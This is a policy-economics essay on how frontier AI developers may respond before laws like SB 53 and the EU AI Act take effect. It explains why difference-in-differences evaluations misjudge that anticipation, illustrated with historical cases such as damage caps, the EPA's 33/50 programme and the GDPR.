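A company that expects a law may act early because it wants the law to match what it already does. In *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell model two competing firms, one of which sells the better product. If that firm can commit to a level of quality before the government sets a minimum standard, the government sets a weaker standard than it otherwise would, and society is worse off. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell warn that long delays in rule-making are dangerous for this reason.

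Anthropic had something to gain from a law modelled on existing practice. When it endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow" and hold all covered models to them. Such a law would require few changes from Anthropic and more from any competitor that had done less. Lyon and Maxwell mention raising rivals' costs as one reason businesses do not always want to prevent regulation. The endorsement doesn't establish that this was Anthropic's motive, because a company that supported the policy on its merits would have written much the same.

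A company may have the more modest aim of good standing with the regulator, which the EU's rules reward directly. According to the Commission's guidelines, quoted by Kodama and Chen, providers that don't sign the code may face more questions because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The guidelines suggest that these providers compare their own measures with the code's. Signing early therefore saves some work later. Hendricks and colleagues likewise found that banks moved sooner when they had more to gain from showing an early commitment.

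But a good impression can backfire. Maxwell points out in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that a firm that does a lot voluntarily reveals that it can comply cheaply. If the law then passes, the regulator may single it out for strict enforcement. A firm with low compliance costs may therefore prefer to look like the rest of its industry so that it can still claim lenient treatment. An AI developer that reasoned this way might hold back or prepare without announcing it.

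### Avoiding the law, or softening a promise

A coming law can also give companies a reason to release a model before its rules apply, instead of complying early. The AI Act encourages this by giving models already on the market a two-year grace period. In California, a developer that deployed a model on 31 December 2025 did not owe the transparency report that the same release would have required the next day. xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025 fits this pattern, but a company racing its competitors would have released it then anyway.

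A company can also try to stay below a law's threshold. Hendricks and colleagues found that banks above a proposed limit on one type of asset cut their holdings before the rule was final. An AI developer could likewise stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations. This would help a newcomer more than an established company, because a single model above that line brings a developer under SB 53, and making the next model smaller would not remove it from the law's scope. In Europe, a developer that stays below the threshold might still be covered.

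Softening a safety promise is an easy way for a company to reduce its legal risk before a law takes effect. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked its reputation. SB 53 added a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promises to reassess its models every three months, anyone who learns the dates can tell whether it has kept that promise, but a promise to reassess them "regularly" is nearly impossible to break. Two companies may do the same work, but the one with the precise promise faces the greater legal risk.

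The good-faith exception does not obviously help the more precise company. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the ban on false statements exempts those "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". That exception covers a company's statements, but the law separately penalises a failure to follow the framework, and an honest company can still fail to follow it.

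The fine is a weak reason for a large developer to comply early, because a single maximum fine is less than 0.2% of its yearly revenue. Several violations would cost more, and a lawsuit by the Attorney General would bring bad publicity, which may well worry a company more than the money.

SB 53 also lists topics that a framework must cover, so a developer cannot protect itself by leaving one out, such as the security of its model weights. But the law mostly requires the developer to describe its approach to those topics, and leaves the level of protection up to the developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that nothing in the law prevents a company from writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The legal point seems right, though the group was campaigning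 against SB 53 as a national model and chose an extreme case that few companies would want to defend in public.

The same group's claim that a company can discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy" is less convincing, because the company must also publicly justify any material change. A weak justification may satisfy the statute, but critics can then see which change to question. This duty, like the fine, began on 1 January 2026. The easiest time to soften a promise was therefore just before that date, when a company did not have to give a reason and the old promise was not yet enforceable.

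xAI did not take that opportunity. It dropped its two numerical conditions for deployment only in June 2026, when the law already applied. Perhaps xAI was confident of meeting them. A precise promise carries little legal risk if the company is sure to keep it, so the incentive is really to avoid promises that might fail. A company can do that by making them vague, but also by making them easy.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document, as Anthropic does with its voluntary scaling policy. If courts accept the separation, the company risks a fine only for the promises in its compliance document. Anthropic relaxed the voluntary policy in February 2026 but gave competition as the reason, so promises can become vaguer for reasons other than the law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company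 would not follow in practice, though it raised the concern that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

Companies have the most reason to make their commitments weak or vague under a law like California's, where each company largely writes the standard it must meet. Other rules reduce that incentive. New York will require more detail than California, and the first version of its law would also have barred dangerous releases regardless of what the company had promised. The EU's Code requires a signatory's security goal to cover at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing.

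### Why a firm may wait

A firm that prepares for a draft law may prepare for duties that the final law doesn't impose on it. During drafting, SB 53 lost a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and its revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). A developer with revenue of $300 million could have spent months preparing for duties that ended up applying only to larger companies.

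The cost model can include this risk. If there is an 80% chance that what the firm adopts now will satisfy the final text, and the firm otherwise has to start again at the rushed price of 15, the threshold for acting early rises from 67% to 83%. The 75% chance that at least one of the two independent bills passes is then no longer enough to make the firm move early.

Congress could also override the state laws. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz pushed for a federal law to block them. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* recounts that senators from both parties stopped one such attempt, partly over concerns about states' rights. In the two-bill example, one federal law could cancel both state laws, so even if the final text is certain, the firm waits when the chance of such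 an override is more than one in nine. Even after a governor has signed a bill, a firm with these costs should wait if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Congress will cancel the law before it takes effect.

This assumes that Congress would not replace the state laws with something similar. The United States Studies Centre expected further state laws to increase the pressure for a federal one, and Anthropic called for national transparency rules with a minimum set of standards. A developer that expected such a federal law would lose little by preparing for California's. Congress also cannot cancel the developer's duties in the EU.

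Delay is a milder risk, but it has already happened in New York and Illinois. A company that hired an auditor for the earlier Illinois date would have paid for a year of audits that the state did not yet require. Delay also gives companies that waited more time to prepare, which reduces the extra cost of rushing.

A company's opposition to a bill is poor evidence that it is waiting to comply. Hendricks and colleagues found that the banks most affected by the Basel proposal lobbied against it while changing their business to comply. OpenAI and Google could likewise have argued against state laws in 2025 while preparing for them.

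## Why do before-and-after comparisons give the wrong answer?

If companies prepare early, their conduct just before a law's effective date already reflects the law. An analyst who uses those months as the baseline treats part of the law's effect as normal behaviour and subtracts it. An earlier baseline avoids this, but the comparison then includes everything else that has changed since then.

A company can be scored out of 100 for how much of a fixed list of safety practices it follows. On any date it has two possible scores, one with the law and one without it, which economists call potential outcomes. The law's effect is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both, because the company either faces the law or doesn't, so any estimate of the effect needs a stand-in for the missing score.

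A simple before-and-after comparison uses the company's own earlier score as the stand-in. That works only if the company would otherwise have stood still. Difference-in-differences instead uses a second group, which the law does not cover, to estimate how much the regulated group would have changed anyway:

*effect = (change among the regulated) − (change among the unregulated)*

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that this method relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that the average scores of the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. The groups can start at different levels. If the regulated companies began 30 points ahead, the method still works as long as the gap would have stayed at 30 without the law.

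The no-anticipation assumption is that knowing a rule was coming did not change how companies behaved in the baseline period. Roth and colleagues call it "important and often hidden" because many studies rely on it without saying so. Researchers also rarely state the method's assumption that regulating one company does not change what another does.

### A worked example

Suppose the regulated companies score an average of 40 for their safety practices before anyone proposes a bill, 70 after the governor signs it and 80 after it takes effect. Their practices were improving anyway, so without the bill they would have scored 40, 50 and 60. The bill had therefore raised their average score by 20 at signature, before any duty applied, and the difference was still 20 after it took effect.

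The unregulated companies score 40, 50 and 60, so the parallel-trends assumption holds exactly. In the last row of the table, they copy their regulated rivals and score 70 instead of 60.

| Comparison | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated group, from signature | 80 − 70 | 10 |
| Regulated group, from before the bill | 80 − 40 | 40 |
| Difference-in-differences, from signature | (80 − 70) − (60 − 50) | 0 |
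| Difference-in-differences, from before the bill | (80 − 40) − (60 − 40) | 20 |
| The same, if the unregulated group copies | (80 − 40) − (70 − 40) | 10 |

Only one of the five answers is right. The simple comparison that starts when the law was signed misses 20 points of early preparation but includes 10 points of ordinary improvement, so the two errors partly cancel. Difference-in-differences from the same baseline removes the ordinary improvement but still misses all 20 points of early preparation. The more sophisticated method is therefore further from the truth, and an analyst who trusted it would report that the law did nothing.

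### The decision and the start date

In its usual mathematical form, the no-anticipation assumption is that a company's baseline score is the same whether or not the law applies to it later. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud, 2025) points out that this only rules out the future affecting the past. The assumption would hold even if every company had rushed to prepare, because nothing that happens in 2026 can alter what a company did in 2025. Researchers are worried about a different problem, which is that a planned law changes companies' conduct before it starts.

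Piccininni and colleagues therefore separate the decision to have a policy, P, from its implementation, A. The baseline measurement falls between the two. Their version of the assumption is that P had no average effect on the baseline outcomes of those who went on to implement the policy. Unlike the usual formula, this can be false, as it is in the example, where P had raised the baseline score from 50 to 70.

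"The effect of the law" can then mean two things. The effect of P compares the world with one in which nobody decided to have the law. The effect of A compares it with one in which the law was on the books but never started, say because Congress cancelled it at the last moment. In the example the effect of P is 20, but the effect of A depends on what the companies would have done after a cancellation:

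| What the companies would have done | Final score without A | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|
| Undone their preparations | 60 | 20 |
| Kept them, but stopped improving | 70 | 10 |
| Kept them and continued to improve | 80 | 0 |

Difference-in-differences gives an estimate of 0 when it uses the signature baseline. This estimate is wrong for P in every row, but it is correct for A in the last row because those companies would have reached 80 even if the duties had never begun.

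In the first row, the decision affects the final score only by leading to the law taking effect. Piccininni and colleagues prove that the estimate then equals the effect of A minus the anticipation effect, here 20 − 20 = 0. Their proof also assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the decision, and that the law always takes effect after a decision.

The paper illustrates the distinction with a made-up case about defective cars. The authorities in some regions decide to seize the cars, which takes two days, but drivers hear about the defect at once and switch to replacements. On the day of the seizure, an affected region has 8 accidents on average, as many as it would have had without the seizure. Without the decision it would have had 12, so the decision prevented four accidents and the seizure prevented none. Difference-in-differences correctly gives zero for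 the seizure, but anyone who took that as the effect of the whole policy would conclude that the policy was useless.

A legislator considering a similar AI law in another state needs to know the effect of P. If Congress is thinking of cancelling a state law that companies have already prepared for, it needs to know something closer to the effect of A. For New York's RAISE Act, as amended, only P can have had an effect so far.

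The AI laws don't fit the two-step scheme perfectly. For SB 53, P was a series of steps from the bill's introduction to its signature. Each step made the law more likely, and a company could have responded to any of them. The EU's rules also have a separate enforcement date, so a company may respond to the decision, to the start of its duties or to the prospect of a fine.

### Moving the baseline back

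The simplest fix is to use an earlier baseline. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) describes this as "backing up" the analysis until the baseline is far enough before the policy starts. In the example, this gives the right answer, 20. This approach requires data from before anyone responded, and two groups whose outcomes would have stayed parallel throughout the longer period without the policy.

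Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, formalize this as limited anticipation. The researcher specifies the most periods by which anyone responded early and uses the last period before that window as the baseline. For SB 53, whose duties began in the first quarter of 2026, a one-quarter window puts the baseline in the third quarter of 2025. A four-quarter window puts it in the fourth quarter of 2024, just before lawmakers introduced the bill.

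Callaway and Sant'Anna show that allowing for more anticipation means relying more heavily on parallel trends. The two groups need to stay parallel only from the third quarter of 2025 with the one-quarter window, but from the end of 2024 with the four-quarter window, which includes the months when the EU's Code was finished and its duties began to apply.

Even a baseline at the end of 2024 may be too late, because companies may already have responded to SB 1047 by then. A baseline before 2024 would leave very little to measure, since METR dates the first published safety frameworks to September 2023. No frameworks existed before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Researchers could score other practices that far back, such as what companies published about a model at release, but models were so much weaker then that a low score would mean something different.

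The csdid documentation's *Anticipation* page, a guide to software for this method, recommends setting the window from the institutional record, such as when officials announced or signed the policy or when people came to expect it. It warns that trying several windows and keeping the one in which the two groups' earlier trends look most alike invalidates the check on those trends. If the record doesn't show which window to use, the page suggests, among other options, reporting the results with no window and with a one-period window side by side.

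Many researchers delete the announcement period from their data instead. This changes the estimate when the baseline is an average over several periods. In the example, the average of the first two periods is 55 for the regulated group and 45 for the unregulated group, so the estimate is (80 − 55) − (60 − 45) = 10. Deleting the middle period, which is the announcement period, brings the estimate back to 20.

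*Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (Gong 2022) notes that researchers justify deleting the months before a policy by arguing that anticipation happens only within a fixed time before it. If they delete too few months, some of the anticipation stays in the baseline. Suppose the regulated companies had already reached 50 in the summer before signature, when they would otherwise have been at 45, like the unregulated companies. An analyst who deletes only the months after signature and uses that summer as the baseline gets (80 − 50) − (60 − 45) = 15 instead of 20. The missing 5 points are the companies' response to the bill while it was still being debated.

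### Giving a range instead of a number

Researchers who can't find a clean baseline can still try to bound the law's true effect. Gong assumes that the share of regulated units that acted early is below some cap under 100%, and that their early response was no larger than the law's eventual effect. If the early and eventual effects have the same sign, the true effect lies between the ordinary estimate and that estimate divided by one minus the cap.

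Suppose the regulated group in the example had reached only 65 at signature, because some companies waited. Difference-in-differences from signature then gives (80 − 65) − (60 − 50) = 5. With different caps on the share of early movers, the method gives these ranges:

| Cap on the share that acted early | Range for the true effect |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 to 10 |
| 75% | 5 to 20 |
| 90% | 5 to 50 |

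The true effect is still 20. A cap of 50% gives a range that excludes it, while a cap of 90% gives a range too wide to be very useful. In the original example, the ordinary estimate is 0, and the method returns 0 whatever the cap because it only multiplies the estimate. The error comes from the cap, because every company in that example had fully prepared by signature, which the method rules out.

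A cap well below 100% is hard to defend for frontier developers, because there are few of them, they follow legislation closely, and some lobbied on these bills. Gong's other assumption, that people should respond less to an uncertain policy than to one that has arrived, is also doubtful. It is reasonable if the policy stays the same, but a company that prepared for SB 1047, or for the first version of the RAISE Act, may have done more than the final laws required.

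Anticipation can also make the estimate too high. Companies might rush to release models without safety reports before the duties start, or weaken their promises. If this lowered the regulated group's score at signature to 40, when it would otherwise have been 50, difference-in-differences from that baseline would give (80 − 40) − (60 − 50) = 30. This would overstate the law's effect, because part of the rise only reversed a fall that the law had caused.

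So far the unregulated group has been a perfect guide to what the regulated companies would have done. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, drops this assumption as well and shows that:

*true effect = estimate + anticipation effect − departure from parallel trends*

The anticipation effect here is the effect the law already had on the regulated group during the baseline period. The departure is how much faster that group would have improved than the comparison group after the baseline period if there had been no law. If a researcher places no limits on either, the data are compatible with any effect of the law, positive or negative.

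Earlier data can't separate the two either. In the original example, the regulated group gained 20 points more than the unregulated group between the first period and signature. All 20 could be early preparation, or the regulated companies could have been improving faster anyway. Researchers often test whether two groups moved together before a policy, but either explanation could account for a gap in that test. Finding no gap is not very reassuring, since Roth and colleagues note that such tests often fail to detect real differences in trend.

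Fenaroli gets further by assuming that the later departure from parallel trends was at most some multiple of the largest earlier one. With a multiple of one, the formulas give these ranges for the example, measured from signature:

| How much of the 20-point gap was anticipation | Range for the true effect |
|---|---|
| None | −20 to 20 |
| At least 15 points, but no more than 20 | 10 to 20 |
| All of it | 20 |

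Assuming that companies anticipated the law narrows the range. Evidence about their motives, such as a compliance document that names SB 53, is therefore statistically useful even if it doesn't measure the size of the effect. It can help justify attributing part of an early change to the law.

Fenaroli recommends judging how much anticipation is realistic against a benchmark from a clean announcement window, which is a period between a policy's announcement and its start when the announcement explains the change. The three months between SB 53's signature and its effective date were not clean, because the EU's duties had recently begun and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act before the three months ended. A change in December 2025 could therefore be a response to any of the three laws.

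### Too few companies

All of these methods become unreliable when a law covers only a few companies. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) reports simulations of a policy that had no effect, with 100 untreated units for comparison. A standard test should wrongly report an effect 5% of the time. It did so 15% of the time with five treated units, 35% with two, and 84% with one.

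The test goes wrong because it has to estimate how much the treated units vary by chance. A few treated units give little information about that, and a single one gives none. Alvarez and colleagues stress that the number of treated units matters, not their share of the total, so adding hundreds of small software firms to the comparison group would not solve the problem.

Methods for cases with few treated units need extra data. Some use many untreated units to estimate chance variation, which assumes that treated and untreated units vary in the same way. Others use many earlier periods. Frontier AI is short of both, since METR counts twelve companies with a published framework, and none of the frameworks is much more than three years old.

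Suppose a law covered seven of the twelve companies, and chance made each company's change in score vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. The estimated effect would then have a standard error of about 9 points. A true effect of 20 points would be just barely distinguishable from chance, and an effect of 10 points would not be.

Measuring more often would add less information than expected, because companies rewrite their frameworks at long and irregular intervals. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic issued no new version of its scaling policy between May 2025 and February 2026, so monthly scores for that document would be the same eight times in a row.

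### No untouched comparison group

The unregulated group is harder to find than the regulated one. METR lists six organisations that joined the Seoul pledge, at the summit or later, but had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Although they develop similar technology, they don't work well as an unregulated group because they made the same pledge as the companies that did publish, which gives them their own reason to change. Mistral, as a French company, also has to follow the EU's rules.

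Smaller American developers may also be preparing. SB 53's heavier duties depend on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company can see months ahead that it will cross the $500 million threshold. According to the csdid documentation, companies that come under a rule later are not clean comparisons if they are already anticipating it. The software removes them from the comparison group once their own anticipation window opens, but with so few companies, each removal shrinks that group substantially.

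Companies that never come under the law may still respond to it. They can copy their rivals' frameworks, or their customers may start to expect the same safeguards. In *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, Mealli and Viviens (2025) prove that the method then measures the effect on the regulated group minus the effect on the unregulated group. In the last row of the worked example, the law raised the regulated score by 20 and the unregulated score by 10, so the estimate was 10.

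An estimate of zero could therefore mean that the law changed nothing, or that it changed both groups equally. A positive estimate could in principle even come from a law that made both groups worse, if it harmed the unregulated group more. A law that set a standard for the whole industry would appear to have failed by this measure, although many of its supporters would consider setting that standard its greatest success.

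Regulated companies also influence each other. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, treats this as a separate source of error, because each company's change reflects both its own duties and how the law changed other companies' behaviour. If OpenAI publishes more because Google did, the estimate captures the effect of regulating both. That may help a legislator judge the law as a whole, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the law covered one more company.

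Butts studied policies that apply within geographical borders, where places far from the border can serve as an unaffected comparison group. AI developers compete for the same customers wherever they are based, so a developer's distance from the place that passed a law does little to keep it unaffected.

Another option is a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unregulated companies whose combined practices tracked the regulated company's before the law. This can make the spillover problem worse. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) explains that the weights may fall on the units that the policy affects indirectly. An unregulated developer whose practices had always followed Anthropic's would get a large weight in a synthetic Anthropic, but it would also be among the most likely to copy Anthropic's response to SB 53.

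### Other laws and better models

The comparison can still work when laws overlap. A developer that SB 53 does not cover may still fall under the AI Act, which has a lower computing threshold. If the Act changed the conduct of covered and uncovered developers by the same amount, that change cancels out, and the estimate shows what SB 53 added. But a large company with a legal department in Brussels may well have responded sooner than a start-up, in which case the Act's effect would not fully cancel out.

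Rising capabilities are a more serious problem because the state laws apply to the developers that train models with the most computing power. Their models are likely to be the first that can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, so these developers would need stronger safeguards sooner than others even if no legislature had acted. xAI's tighter safeguards against cyberattacks in June 2026 may be an example.

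Suppose better models alone would have taken the regulated group to 70 by the final period, while the unregulated group, with weaker models, reached 60. The law's true effect is then 10, but a difference-in-differences estimate with a pre-bill baseline still gives 20. Moving the baseline earlier to correct for anticipation makes this error more likely, because the two groups' models have more time to diverge.

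Researchers could compare companies whose models are equally capable. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method allows this because it assumes parallel trends only among units with similar characteristics, but each regulated company then needs a similar unregulated one. Few such matches exist, since any American developer with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations has at least some duties under SB 53.

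A well-funded start-up could train a model above the threshold but, under the revenue test, would not have to publish a safety framework if it earned less than $500 million a year. Comparing such start-ups with their larger rivals would come closest to isolating the effect of that duty. But there can only be a few such start-ups, and any that expected to grow would have reason to write a framework anyway.

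## What happened when earlier regulations were announced in advance?

Economists have looked for early responses to laws in data such as the number of doctors in a state and the age at which landowners cut down their trees. These data are far better than those available for frontier AI, but even with thousands of observations, economists often struggled to tell an early response from a change that was happening anyway.

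### Doctors and damage caps

Between 1985 and 1998, nineteen US states capped punitive damages, which courts award on top of any compensation to punish outrageous misconduct. Many insurers don't cover these damages, so a cap lowers doctors' financial risk of practising in a state. *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation* (Malani and Reif, 2015) tested whether caps attracted doctors. It compared yearly counts of doctors in ten high-risk specialties in states that adopted a cap and states that did not, from five years before each cap to four years after it.

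The supply of doctors started to rise well before the caps passed. A standard analysis, which assumes that nobody responded early, estimated the effect of a cap at 1.1%. Malani and Reif then modelled doctors who also respond to the laws they expect. A doctor who opens a practice will probably stay for years, so a cap that is still two years away already affects the decision to open one.

In their model, a cap that is in force this year raises the supply of doctors by *β*. Each further year in which doctors expect a cap adds a fraction *θ* of what the year before it added. The effect of a permanent cap is then:

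*β + βθ + βθ² + … = β / (1 − θ)*

In one version of the estimate, *β* is 0.7% and *θ* is 0.735, which gives an effect of 2.6%. A year before the cap starts, the sum lacks only its first term, so supply is already 1.9% higher. Another version gives an effect of 2.2%. Allowing for anticipation at least doubled the estimate, because the standard analysis had treated part of the response as normal.

This result is fragile. The method needs data that reflect what doctors expected, and Malani and Reif used doctor numbers from later years. When they used earlier years instead, the effect shrank to 0.3% and was indistinguishable from zero. The gap between 1.1% and 2.6% is not statistically significant either. Allowing each state its own steady trend mattered more than accounting for anticipation, and cut one version of the standard estimate from 4.5% to 0.6%. Such a trend may remove differences between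 states that have nothing to do with the caps, but it can also absorb a gradual early response to them.

Another possible explanation for the early rise is that states passed caps because of what was happening to their doctors. Malani and Reif admit that they have "no clean test" to separate this from anticipation, but they make a good circumstantial case for the latter. Most of the caps covered every industry, and doctors' lobbyists had concentrated on other reforms. The caps of the 1990s followed a $2.7 million award against McDonald's over spilled coffee. If states had acted to stop doctors from leaving, the supply of doctors should have been falling beforehand, as it was before caps on total damages, which did target doctors.

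Malani and Reif also had to show that doctors could have known tort reform was coming. In Pennsylvania, they found 84 articles about tort reform in two large newspapers during the four years before the state's cap. But Pennsylvania's cap applied only to medical cases, so their preferred estimate excludes the state.

Later evidence suggests more caution about the size of the effect. *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians* (2016) examined nine states that, between 2002 and 2005, capped a different kind of damages, those for non-economic harm such as pain and suffering. It found no evidence that the total number of doctors treating patients rose.

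The circumstantial case would be much weaker for AI. Malani and Reif could argue that the caps had little to do with doctors, but California wrote SB 53 specifically for AI developers and modelled it partly on their existing practices. If those practices were improving before the law, the improvement may have influenced the law as well as resulted from it.

### Counting from before the programme

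In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to voluntarily reduce their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals. The goals were a 33% cut by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995, but the EPA measured both from 1988, three years before the programme began. About 1,300 companies joined, and according to the EPA, emissions reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

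The official figure therefore includes any reductions that companies made before receiving an invitation, as well as any they would have made later without the programme.

The early reductions may help explain why the programme existed. According to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, many companies had become more active on the environment by the late 1980s, and the programme was one result of their willingness to act.

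Later evaluations avoided the baseline problem by comparing companies that joined with companies that did not. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry and found that participants cut their releases by more than non-participants, even after correcting for differences between the two groups. They also found that companies joined for public recognition and to avoid the costs of liability and mandatory regulation.

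Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied manufacturers in 19 industry groups and attributed the decline between 1991 and 1995 to a trend independent of the programme. Innes and Sam (2008) trace the disagreement to time effects, which account for changes that affect all companies in a given year. The programme's effect disappears when the analysis includes time effects. Companies could not join before 1991, so without time effects, a general decline after that date can look like a result of joining.

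Vidovic and Khanna's later study, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (2011), compared 2,034 individual facilities, all owned by companies that had joined the program. Some facilities had also made their own commitments to the EPA, but these were not associated with lower emissions. The comparison would miss the program's effect if companies cut emissions at all their sites, whether or not each site had made a commitment. Vidovic and Khanna report that Bi and Khanna (2009), who also included facilities of companies that had not joined, found a significant reduction in emissions.

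The evidence leans against a large effect, and certainly against the official figure of 50%. It would be a similar mistake to count all the AI safety frameworks published since early 2023, when there were none, and credit SB 53 with all of them.

### Cutting the trees first

Some landowners anticipated the US Endangered Species Act by destroying the habitat it was meant to protect. The Act forbids owners to damage the habitat of an endangered species living on their land, but they are free to clear that habitat before the species arrives. The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old, so owners who cut their pines young are unlikely to attract it. Protecting enough forest for one colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber sales.

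*Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tests whether forest owners were more likely to cut their trees where the risk of woodpeckers moving in was higher. It uses surveys of 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina from 1984–85 and 1989–90, and measures the risk by counting the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. The test adjusts for the age and value of the timber, the tree species and site quality.

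The estimated chance that a 50-year-old stand would be cut was 44.1% with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171 colonies, the average for plots in the Sandhills, the region with the most woodpeckers. Owners in such areas also cut their trees about three years younger, on average, than owners with only a few colonies nearby. Lueck and Michael doubt that every owner made this small adjustment. The average would fall by the same three years if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70.

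By the study's estimate, the trees that owners cut early in the Sandhills could have supported between 21 and 67 colonies. This was a substantial loss, since only 84 colonies lived on private land there in the early 1980s. However, the Act also stopped owners from clearing land where woodpeckers already lived. The study could not measure how much habitat this saved, so its data cannot show whether the Act did more harm than good.

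The design has weaknesses too. The result for colonies within five miles, where the risk should have been greatest, was not statistically significant. Lueck and Michael suggest that some of those plots may already have had woodpeckers, which would have made cutting illegal. And because woodpeckers were concentrated in the Sandhills, other features of that region may explain some of the difference.

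Two other studies support the main finding. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber, and to clear whole stands when they did. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) estimated that the Act sped up land development by roughly a year.

The pattern of early cutting also weakened when the threat of restrictions eased. In a draft paper, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in data from the 1990s. In 1992 the authorities had drafted rules that roughly halved the acreage owners had to protect for each woodpecker colony. From 1995 they also promised no further restrictions to owners who looked after an agreed number of woodpeckers. A decline in early cutting is what one would expect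 if fear of the Act had caused it, although timber markets may have changed as well.

Anyone who started measuring after the early cutting would miss the damage and see only the habitat that the Act preserved. Similarly, anyone who took a baseline just after an AI developer had weakened its safety promises would miss the loss.

### Cheaper coal

The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act capped the sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit and let plant owners trade emission allowances. The programme's first full year was 1995, but emissions had been falling since 1985. This looks like a clear case of companies preparing for a law, especially since power plants need years to change their equipment.

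Ellerman and Montero (1998), in *The declining trend in sulfur dioxide emissions*, found that emissions fell between 1985 and 1993 for reasons largely unrelated to the law. The main reason was that railways had lowered their rates for carrying low-sulphur coal from the western states to Midwestern plants, which had been burning dirtier coal. Many plants could now save money by switching to coal that also cut their emissions.

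Rail rates can help distinguish between the two explanations. If cheaper coal was the cause, emissions should have fallen most at plants where western coal had become cheap to deliver. If plants were preparing for the law, emissions should also have fallen where coal prices had not changed. This test is imperfect because the law may have given railways a reason to invest in carrying more low-sulphur coal, but that incentive can't easily explain a decline that began five years before the law passed.

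Some companies probably prepared too much. Sulfur dioxide allowances turned out to be far cheaper than expected. In *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices*, Montero and Ellerman (1998) attribute this mainly to mistaken expectations, made worse by irreversible investments. A company that had installed expensive equipment because it expected high prices could not undo the decision when prices stayed low, so its emissions remained lower than the law alone would have made worthwhile.

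Both findings can be true, because a general trend can account for most of an early change while a few companies also respond to the law. In AI, such a trend might come from safety testing becoming cheaper or from business customers demanding it.

### Privacy policies before the GDPR

The closest parallel to the AI laws is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU adopted it in 2016 and gave companies until 25 May 2018 to comply. Like SB 53, it had a fixed start date and required companies to publish documents about their practices, but it gave them two years to prepare instead of three months.

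Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, followed 6,759 websites drawn from the 500 most popular in each of the 28 EU member states. They scanned the sites about once a month from January to October 2018, with extra scans in May, and used the Internet Archive to recover privacy policies from March 2016 onwards. To detect changes, they split each policy into sentences and counted how many sentences two versions shared.

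Half of the websites updated their policies in the month before the deadline, and 15% had made no change since the EU adopted the law. Another 118 sites updated their policies in the month after the deadline, for the first time since early 2016. The average policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,044 in March 2018 and 3,603 by late May.

Most sites already had a policy, so the share that published one rose only from 79.6% in January to 84.5% after the deadline. The increase was largest where policies had been least common. In Latvia, the share rose from 59.9% to 75.6%, while in the UK it rose by less than two points to 97.2%. If SB 53 affected whether companies publish a safety framework, the effect would likewise be easiest to see among companies that didn't already have one.

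For most users, the law's arrival meant longer privacy policies and more notices, but about as much tracking as before. The share of sites with notices about cookies, the small files that many sites use to track visitors, rose from 46.1% to 62.1%. Degeling and colleagues found that the average website used 3.5 outside tracking services in January, with no significant change by June. Among the sites that no longer loaded trackers in June, 146 had stopped using them altogether and 37 now waited for the visitor's consent.

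Degeling and colleagues got two years of old policies from the archive, but they had no tracking data from before the winter of 2017–18. If websites had removed trackers in 2016 or 2017 because the GDPR was coming, the study would have missed it. The finding that tracking did not change therefore applies only to the last few months before the deadline and the first weeks after it. The researchers also had no comparison group of websites outside the law's reach.

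The share of sites that automatically used a secure connection rose from 59.9% in December 2017 to 80.2% in November 2018. Adoption sped up around the GDPR deadline, but encryption was spreading across the web anyway. Without a comparison group of sites that the GDPR did not affect, it is hard to say how much the law added.

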